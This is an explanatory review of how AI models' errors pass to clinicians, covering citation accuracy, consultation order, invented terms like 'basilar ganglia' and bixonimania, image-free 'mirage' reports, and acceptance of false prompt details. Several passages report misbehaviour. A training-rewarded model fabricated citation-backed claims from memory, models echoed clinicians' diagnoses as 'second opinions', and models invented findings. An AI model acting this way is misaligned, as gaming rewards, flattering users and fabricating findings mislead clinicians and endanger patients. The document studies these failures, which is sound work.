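In early 2024, the main worry was that models cited sources that did not exist. Stanford HAI researchers tested five models, all now obsolete, and reported that four of them produced a significant share of invalid web addresses. GPT-4 with web search avoided that problem, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

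Invented references have since become rare in tools that search the medical literature. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, gave in reply to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as fabricated. General chatbots have done much worse. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared orthopaedic citations with the PubMed database of medical articles and found that only 49.34% had fully correct details, though it treated a small typing error the same as a wrong title. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated.

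None of these three studies tested whether the sources supported the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 evaluations, found no fabricated citations either, but found errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. It also found that the tool often reinforced clinicians' decisions and seldom changed them. This reinforcement is welcome when the decision is right, but it also gives clinicians references for wrong decisions.

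Studies that do test whether citations support the accompanying claims find that they often don't. Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, had four models answer 500 biomedical questions from article abstracts, then used another program to check each citation against its sentence. Only 27 to 41% of the citations supported their sentences. Giving the models the right documents from the start improved their answers but hardly changed how often their citations were supportive, so poor searching cannot be the main cause of the unsupported sentences.

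Training may be part of the reason models give citations that don't support their claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports on a model that its developers had rewarded only for reaching the right final answer, whether or not its citations were accurate. The model kept the format of numbered citations but filled in claims from memory, and 31.8% of its claims had either no citation or none that supported them.

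Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models more strictly, including several recent ones. The models answered 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes from four American guidelines, and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Most could do this, including Claude Opus 5, which attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims. But the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. An AI judge made these assessments, and two human annotators agreed with it closely on a sample of 70.

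Where a claim lacked full support, the quotation had usually left out a detail, so the low figures do not mean that the other claims were false. For all but three small models, more than 98% of the claims with a quotation had at least partial support from it. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. When the judge searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the missing details had a basis in the text.

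Some did not, and a doctor cannot tell which from the quotation. A doctor who checks the aspirin advice sees three details match and has little reason to doubt the fourth. If the fourth were wrong, it would still go into the record, and the doctor would truthfully remember having checked the source. In 40 of its claims, Claude Opus 5 also stated a recommendation more strongly than the quotation did, as when "should" becomes "must", which is easy to miss when the drug and the disease are right.

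The 27% and 98% figures differ mostly because they define support differently. Ma and colleagues asked whether a citation supported its whole sentence, while the 98% figure also counts partial support. A company that advertises "98% of claims supported by sources" and a critic who says most citations fail could be describing the same answers.

Software could catch some of these errors before a doctor reads them. Caruzzo and colleagues tested a check that the cited evidence concerns the right drug or disease. It caught 98.7% of the misattributed answers, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were misattributed. Zhang and colleagues told the models that the quotations must support every point of a claim, which helped most of them but did not close the gap. Chanda and colleagues suggest that tools should warn the doctor when the search found little, and indicate whether a passage proves the answer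 or only shares its subject. These checks all compare a claim with its source, so they could still pass the advice to take doxycycline. The guideline does recommend it for rosacea, and the doctor would have to remember that the patient is pregnant.

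## Whether the clinician or the model answers first

A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can compare it with the model's answer. A hospital could therefore ask its doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they consult a model, as Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to do. This might make doctors less likely to follow a false answer, but it might also make them less likely to change their minds when the model is correct.

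### Access to a better answer

Research on the order of consultation became more urgent after Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, that access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' scores. They gave 50 US physicians an hour for up to six vignettes. All could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher after adjustment (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources (2 to 30).

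All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the model. They may have rejected correct advice, but the trial did not measure how often. When GPT-4 worked alone, it used a prompt that the researchers had refined, while the physicians wrote their own prompts and may have received worse answers. The scoring probably favoured GPT-4 too. Of the 19 points available for each case, 15 were for listing plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against them, and only two were for the final diagnosis. A physician who recognised the disease at once but wrote little would have scored badly.

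### Two orders in one trial

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same vignettes and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to work as a collaborator. They recruited 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings, who are fully trained), nearly all in internal medicine.

The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two workflows. In the first-opinion workflow, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their answers. In the second-opinion workflow, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised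 their answers.

No third group worked without the model. The score for conventional resources comes from the first answers of the second-opinion group.

| | Mean score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | |
| Model as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
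| Model alone | 87% | Not reported |

The trial's abstract gives 90% for the model alone, close to its median of 89.5%. Neither group of assisted physicians scored significantly below the model.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the earlier trial, since the model alone scored about the same in both. The design may well have helped, but the physicians were also more used to such tools. About 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Those in the second-opinion group also looked at every case twice, which might have raised their scores a little even without the model.

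The 3-point difference between the two workflows could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the first-opinion group scored 8.9% higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first took physicians an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

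These results do not show which order protects physicians better from a wrong answer. The researchers planted no errors and did not report separate scores for cases in which the model was wrong. The nearest evidence comes from the second-opinion group. After these physicians saw the model's output, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. Some of the 12 may be transferred errors, and others may be cases in which a physician dropped a useful test. In all but one, the score fell by only a single point. The first-opinion group has no such count because its physicians did not answer before seeing the model's output.

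Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians anchor on the model's answer when it comes first, but they did not measure this. One physician in the first-opinion group caught a natural error. The model had written that a patient had a fever, although the temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F (38 °C). When the physician objected, the model wrote that the physician was right.

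### A second opinion that copies the first

The researchers did find that the model anchored on the physician's diagnoses, even though they had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. They took 29 cases from each group and checked whether the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the model had seen the physician's answers. When it had not, its analysis contained all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in only 3% of cases, so such overlap rarely happens by chance. The cases came from only two vignettes, but the difference is large.

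A physician whose first diagnosis is wrong may therefore see the model repeat it in what looks like a second opinion. In the second-opinion group, 97% of physicians agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from the model repeating the physicians' own diagnoses.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how far a mistaken clinician can mislead a model. They gave 61 published cases to 21 configurations of eight models, with and without notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The notes reduced how often the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, between 1.7 and 4.4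 for GPT-5 with it, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The physicians in both trials used GPT-4, which is much older than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a current model might copy less from the clinician.

Beginning the clinician's notes with a short statement of low confidence in the reasoning also helped. The three models tested then included the correct diagnosis about as often as they had without the notes, or slightly more often.

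For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask for the model's diagnosis before sharing their own. A doctor can follow this advice and still commit first by writing down a diagnosis, sending the model only the facts of the case, and comparing the two answers afterwards. The second-opinion workflow required physicians both to commit to an answer and to show it to the model, so its results may understate how much committing first helps on its own.

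### A copilot that listens to the consultation

Doctors start forming a diagnosis while the patient is still talking, which makes it harder to take turns with a model. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a system that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each spoke with 20 simulated patients, voiced by GPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose whether to show or hide the copilot's suggestions in each consultation. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the copilot.

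The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, an adjusted gain of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). Correct first diagnoses rose by 9.2 points, which could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the copilot. The physicians could not look anything up in either condition, so the benefit over normal practice may be smaller.

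The copilot also generated suggestions when the physicians could not see them, so the researchers could estimate how often a physician would have made the same mistake anyway. The table shows how often a physician's first diagnosis matched the copilot's leading suggestions. Suggestions that the researchers did not class as wrong are assumed to be right.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
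|---|---|---|
| Copilot right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Copilot wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Seeing the copilot's suggestions raised physicians' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the physicians moved towards the copilot's answer almost regardless of whether it was correct. They did better overall because it was right more often than not.

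The acceptance rate for wrong suggestions was 57%, but if 40% of the diagnoses would have matched those suggestions anyway, only about eight of the 29 matches were transferred errors. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the adjusted increase in agreement with wrong suggestions was 17.0 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−2.7 to 36.8).

Physicians' diagnoses may have matched the copilot's hidden suggestions so often because the copilot's only information came from the consultation. If a physician never asked about recent travel, neither the physician nor the copilot would suggest a tropical infection. The copilot's agreement would then give the physician very little evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

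The copilot seemed to help most with difficult cases and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter of cases, where accuracy fell by 7.7 points. But the researchers rated each case's difficulty by how physicians without the copilot had done on it, so this pattern may be partly due to chance. A case those physicians got wrong through bad luck would count as difficult, and other physicians would tend to do better on it even if the copilot were useless.

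### The argument against a human check

Clinicians also reject correct advice, and this does more harm as models improve. The physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, with or without AI, at tasks such as diagnosis. They expect a physician who checks the AI's work to make its results worse.

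Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two reviews of how people and AI perform together. A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved the results where people alone outperformed the AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

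The essay offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than a person. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is loss of skill, which researchers have documented among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. Loss of skill would also make hallucination by proxy more likely, since a doctor who is out of practice at diagnosis is less able to notice a model's wrong diagnosis.

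The trials partly support this argument. Physicians in Goh's trial and the earlier trial in Pakistan scored well below the model they were using. But the assisted physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues came close to the model's score, and those in the Madrid simulation did not differ significantly from the copilot working alone. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest loss, but they suggest that involving a physician does not inevitably cause a gap as large as the one in Goh's trial.

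Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. In a written vignette, someone has already questioned the patient and chosen which facts to include. Supporters of a human check count on doctors to contribute the facts that the model lacks, but doctors may use those facts less once they have seen its answer. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Some reduction in the use of the history is reasonable when a good prediction is available, but radiologists reduced it by about 2.6 times as much as the researchers' model of rational behaviour would justify. This weakens the case for a human check as hospitals now organise it and is a reason to have doctors consider the history before they see the prediction.

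People on both sides of the dispute have interests at stake. One of the essay's authors is chief executive of the medical AI company Curai Health, and another is an investor in Curai and OpenAI. On the other side, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes the head of the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, as insisting that physicians "have to be in the loop".

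Removing the clinician would end hallucination by proxy, but the model's false statements would then go straight to the patient, with no doctor who might catch them. According to the essay, patients would still be better off because doctors introduce more errors than they catch. That may prove true for some tasks, but the balance depends partly on how doctors consult the model, which hospitals can change.

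### What committing first protects and what it costs

Experiments comparing the two orders have produced conflicting results on whether doctors who have committed to an answer will accept a correction. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start, and eight saw them only after giving provisional answers. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, where the correct answer is most reliable.

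| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small and could be due to chance. If they are real, committing to an answer first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The Madrid copilot was wrong about that often, on cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, but the veterinary AI was wrong on only 6% of all the findings in the X-rays. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful.

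The radiologists who committed to an answer first revised only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing first did not measurably slow them down, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

Physicians in another experiment were more willing to reconsider. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it with the case, and better at telling right advice from wrong. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to closer reading of the clinical information and the AI's reasons. The radiologists in the veterinary study had only a prediction and a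 confidence score, which gave them little reason to give up their own reading. But the physicians were thinking aloud for the researchers, which may have made them more careful than they would be in a clinic.

A third comparison suggests the opposite. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's answers, which led them to correct 35 to 47% of their initial errors. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answers from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the specialists who answered first ended up agreeing with PULSE more closely.

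PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. The published percentages imply that each specialist who had answered first was right in at most three of those 35, while the physicians who had PULSE from the start were right in between three and 14. Answering first should have the opposite effect. However, the groups were very small and differed in seniority, and the cases PULSE got wrong may also have been hard for the specialists. Huang and colleagues report that physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

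Outside medicine, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wrong advice. Participants judged defendants in criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first.

None of these experiments compared showing clinicians a language model's false paragraph before they answered with showing them the same paragraph afterwards, so it is plausible but not established that answering first protects them. The protection is probably weakest when a doctor has no idea what is wrong with the patient, because a guess written down to satisfy a rule is easy to abandon.

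Answering first seems to take little extra time for a doctor who does have a view. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added at most a minute and a half per case, and part of that was spent pasting answers into the system. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis and keeps it from the model until the model has answered also avoids having the model repeat it back as an apparent second opinion. The greater drawback is that a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may refuse the model's corrections, so a rule to answer first would work better if it required the doctor to give a reason for either accepting or rejecting the model's diagnosis.

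## An invented brain structure and an invented disease

The wrong answers in these experiments mostly named real diseases that the patient did not have. Language models have also named things that do not exist, and at least two of these have got past medical experts and into print. One was a part of the brain, the "basilar ganglia", and the other was an eye condition called bixonimania.

### The "basilar ganglia"

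In May 2024, Google presented Med-Gemini, a family of models it had trained further on medical data. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) describes a version that writes reports on CT scans of the head, and prints one beside the radiologist's report. The model's report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood, but the brain has no "basilar ganglia". The term combines the names of the basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

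The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). None of them caught the error, and Google did not directly answer when asked why. Yet a radiologist who reviewed the paper's chest X-ray examples caught a hallucination in one report. It mentioned an increased depth of the chest, which doctors usually judge from a side view that the model did not have.

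Bryan Moore, a neurologist with expertise in AI, noticed the phrase "basilar ganglia" after seeing the authors promote their paper. He told Google on LinkedIn and contacted the authors. Google then changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the edit, and employees told Moore it was a typo. When Moore criticised the edit publicly, Google restored the model's wording and added an explanation. The paper still contained the phrase when The Verge published its story, on 4 August 2025 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*. Tangermann writes in *Doctors Horrified After Google's Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part* that the error took over a year to catch, but The Verge's account suggests that Moore caught it early and that it took a year to attract wider attention.

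Confusing the two structures could matter because doctors treat them differently. A newly blocked basilar artery is an emergency that can kill the patient, and doctors may try to remove the clot. This infarct was old, so nobody would have rushed the patient to surgery, but its location could still affect which arteries a doctor examines for the cause. A neurologist would probably have guessed that the infarct was in the basal ganglia, because they come in pairs and can have a "left", while the basilar artery is a single vessel in the midline. A doctor from another specialty might have been less sure, or copied the phrase into a referral without thinking about it.

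### A misspelling or a hallucination

Corrado and Barral (2024) say in Google's blog post *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and that the error doesn't change the report's meaning. They also say the model correctly identified something the original radiologist had missed. The mis-transcription explanation is plausible, since radiologists often dictate their reports and the two words sound alike.

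Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge he was "much more likely to believe" that the error was a hallucination. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, said of the difference, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." The word could also have come from correct reports about the lungs, where radiologists use "basilar" to mean the bottom. A human report elsewhere in the Google paper mentions "left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the bottom of the left lung. A model that predicts likely words may have joined the start of one familiar phrase to the end of another.

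Even if the word was a misspelling the model had learned, the model could have made up the infarct. The radiologist's report lists no infarct, and the next sentence of the model's report lists infarction among the things not seen, although that may be a stock phrase about fresh damage. The model did invent findings in other patients. A radiologist graded its reports on 92 head scans and judged that 53% would have led to the right care. In the reports that would have led to the wrong care when the original report would not have, about half the errors were hallucinations, such as nonexistent cysts or bleeding around the brain.

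Google could test its explanation of the word by counting how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the reports it used for training. Outsiders cannot, because the collection is private. Several radiologists could test whether the infarct is real by reading the scan without seeing the model's report. Google presumably had someone confirm the infarct, but a person checking for damage that a report has just described is not giving an independent opinion. Running the model on more scans would help test both the wording and the finding. Google would be right that the meaning was unchanged if the model wrote "basilar ganglia" only for patients with damaged basal ganglia, but the critics would be right if the phrase also appeared for healthy patients or for strokes in the brainstem.

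### An eye condition that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text from the internet ends up in a model's answers. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it and two reports on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review. The second report, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes the disease as a pink tint on the eyelids caused by blue light, and presents a trial that appears to confirm the cause.

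In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she left clues that she thought would catch a human reader's eye. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The report describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and acknowledges funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. A dermatologist could find subtler clues. The report sorts patients into Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

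Chatbots were soon repeating the invention. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Nature, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first, then bixonimania after she had ruled out everything else. Neither account gives a rate, so a doctor's chance of encountering the false diagnosis is unknown.

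She presents the experiment as a lesson about training data, but some of the chatbots may have found the posts by searching the web. They were giving these answers before the second report appeared on 6 May, and companies usually need months to train and release a model. In that case, a doctor who checked the source would have found a real page that supported the answer, and would have had to read far enough to reach the jokes.

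In November 2024, three dermatologists in India repeated the invention in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In their discussion, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cite the fake report. The editor-in-chief retracted the article 16 months later, on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* 11 days after the retraction.

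Doctors stated in print that an invented disease was real, but there is no evidence that they got it from a chatbot. The retraction notice does not mention AI. One of them might have found the report through an ordinary search and read only the abstract, which leaves out the made-up participants and the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The article's remark that research on the mechanism is underway resembles the abstract's closing call for such research. Or a chatbot might have supplied both the sentence and the reference, which would make this a case of hallucination by proxy. Only the authors' drafts or chat records could show which happened. The article also does not report diagnosing bixonimania in any of the 250 patients.

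Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible because a peer-reviewed journal had named it. She offers no measurements, but Shah described a similar case at Providence, where someone mistakenly recorded a positive cancer result as negative and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the error.

### Reports on images that nobody sent

The Google paper and the dermatology article show that an invention can get past expert readers. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other false statements such readers caught. Both inventions were also unusually easy to expose. Anyone with an anatomy textbook can confirm that the basilar ganglia do not exist. If Med-Gemini had reported a "basal ganglia infarct" in a patient who did not have one, probably nobody would have reported the error.

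Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University have since measured how often models produce such unremarkable fabrications. In *Mirage*, they wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without any images. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". The right response is to say that there is no X-ray. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty.

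On average, the models did neither in more than 60% of cases. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* puts the number of models at 12. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100%. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. They reserve "hallucination" for false details added to a real input, but a finding from a scan that does not exist is also an unsupported statement about a patient.

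Some of the answers look like routine medical reports. GPT-5 described a normal chest X-ray under the standard headings "Findings" and "Impression". Gemini 3 Pro reported a large fresh stroke on the left side of a brain and named the artery involved. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the correct features for that tissue.

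The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, again without sending any. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent attention. However, the researchers told the model that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, and models also elaborate on other false details in a prompt. The share of diseases might be lower after an ordinary failed upload.

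Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interfaces that let other software use the models, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt said there was an attachment. A hospital that builds a model into its records system would use a programming interface, and a scan could fail to pass from one program to the other without the doctor noticing. The models in the study are about a year old. Newer models may do better, but Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model sometimes produced mirages more often than earlier versions.

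A doctor who reads only the text is very unlikely to notice a mirage. The anatomy is real, the findings fit the diagnosis, and the text may contain no odd word like "basilar" to prompt a second look. Asking the model to explain itself does not help, because its explanation will describe the same nonexistent image. A radiologist with the scan open could spot the problem at once, but the doctor who ordered the scan may see only the report.

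A mirage can also contain the right diagnosis, because the accompanying text often has enough clues to infer it. Without images, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Test questions probably contain more accidental clues than a hospital's requests do, but a request can also suggest the diagnosis. If a doctor asks about a long-term smoker who is losing weight and coughing blood, a model could report a lung tumour without seeing the scan. As with the Madrid copilot, the model's agreement would do little to confirm the doctor's suspicion, because both relied on the same history.

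Even when a model does receive the image, the wording of the question can change its answer. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, told The Verge that MedGemma, a later Google model, correctly identified a problem on a rib X-ray when her question included the patient's age and sex. When she asked only what the same X-ray showed, it described a normal chest.

Software can make some checks that a reader of the text cannot, such as confirming that an image has arrived before the model answers. Asadi and colleagues also suggest asking the same question with and without the image, since an answer that hardly changes probably depends little on the image. In a companion study, they combined this kind of comparison with other checks in a system that interprets heart images. The individual models still produced mirages, but the system as a whole produced none and remained as accurate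 as before.

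## False details that the model confirms to the clinician

The false findings in a mirage come from the model, but a false detail can also come from the doctor, who types it into the prompt and gets it back with an explanation. Suppose a doctor reads in a referral letter that a patient's chest scan showed enlarged lymph nodes, but the finding belongs to another patient. The doctor asks a model whether the patient's cough could be due to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often enlarges these nodes. The model treats the finding as true and replies that sarcoidosis fits, that the patient's tiredness also points to it, and that a biopsy could confirm it. This seems to the doctor like a second opinion, but the model's only evidence of enlarged nodes was the doctor's mistaken prompt.

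The doctor may then repeat the model's additions as well as the original error. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) lists typing errors, old text copied forward and misheard symptoms as ways a false finding can enter a prompt. The doctor can also introduce a mistaken hypothesis simply by mentioning the suspected diagnosis.

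### Made-up tests and diseases

In *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (Communications Medicine, August 2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York measured how often models accept false details. They created 300 vignettes, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease.

Six models processed the vignettes under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. The first used default settings. In the second, the researchers added a warning, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line reminder to the model that the information might be inaccurate. In the third, they set the temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies, to zero.

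Without the warning, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50 to 82% of outputs, depending on the model and settings. The warning reduced the average from 66% to 44%, while changing the temperature made no significant difference. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. These figures imply that the other five models averaged about 69% without the warning and 48% with it.

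A reply passed if it either questioned the false detail or never mentioned it. That is reasonable for a study of what models say, but a doctor who types in a nonexistent test result will probably go on believing it if the reply ignores it. The pass rate therefore overstates how often a model would have corrected the doctor.

The invented details were also easier to catch than most real mistakes. A model can detect an invented disease because nothing in its training data describes it, unless somebody has published a description, as happened with bixonimania. It cannot detect that a potassium level of 6.2 should have been 4.2 if both values are possible for the patient. Mount Sinai's researchers recommend made-up terms as a simple stress test for hospitals. Failing the test shows that a model accepts false details too readily, but a model that passes could still base a diagnosis on a mistyped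 number.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning in the prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the fabrications but often failed to do so without the warning. A hospital can build such a warning into its software, but a doctor using a free chatbot would have to remember to type it.

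Warnings may help less with other kinds of error. In a later Mount Sinai experiment with 20 models, brief reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). A warning could also make a model flag details as doubtful too readily, including findings that are rare but real. None of these percentages would measure that effect.

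False details are also hard to spot in a familiar format. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers ran more than a million prompts through nine models and found that the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes.

### When the clinician's reasoning becomes the prompt

A doctor's diagnosis can mislead a model even if every finding in the prompt is correct. In the study of 61 published cases described earlier, Lopez and colleagues tested the 21 model configurations with both expert and misleading notes. The expert notes included the correct diagnosis and suitable next steps. The misleading notes left out the diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might suggest. The researchers told the models not to mimic the clinician and to analyse the case independently.

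The researchers also used real notes from the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 28 clinicians had written 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps. In 25 sets, the clinician had missed both the diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it, so the researchers used those sets as misleading input and the other 67 as expert input. They gave the real notes only to GPT-4o.

The table shows how often a model's answer contained at least three of the expert's items. The figures for the published cases are medians across the 21 configurations.

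| | Model had not seen the expert's list | Model had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, published cases | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Next steps, published cases | 20.3% | 53.8% |
| Diagnoses, real clinicians | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Next steps, real clinicians | 12.6% | 75.2% |

Some of this extra agreement was useful. Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 configurations improved. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21. On these averages, sharing a diagnosis would improve the model's answers if clinicians' lists included the right one more than about a fifth of the time.

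But that calculation measures the wrong benefit. When the expert's list already contains the correct diagnosis, a model that copies it gives the expert no new information, though it can still help by moving that diagnosis to the top, which happened more often in all 21 configurations. Clinicians whose lists lack the correct diagnosis need the most help, and sharing those lists made the model worse.

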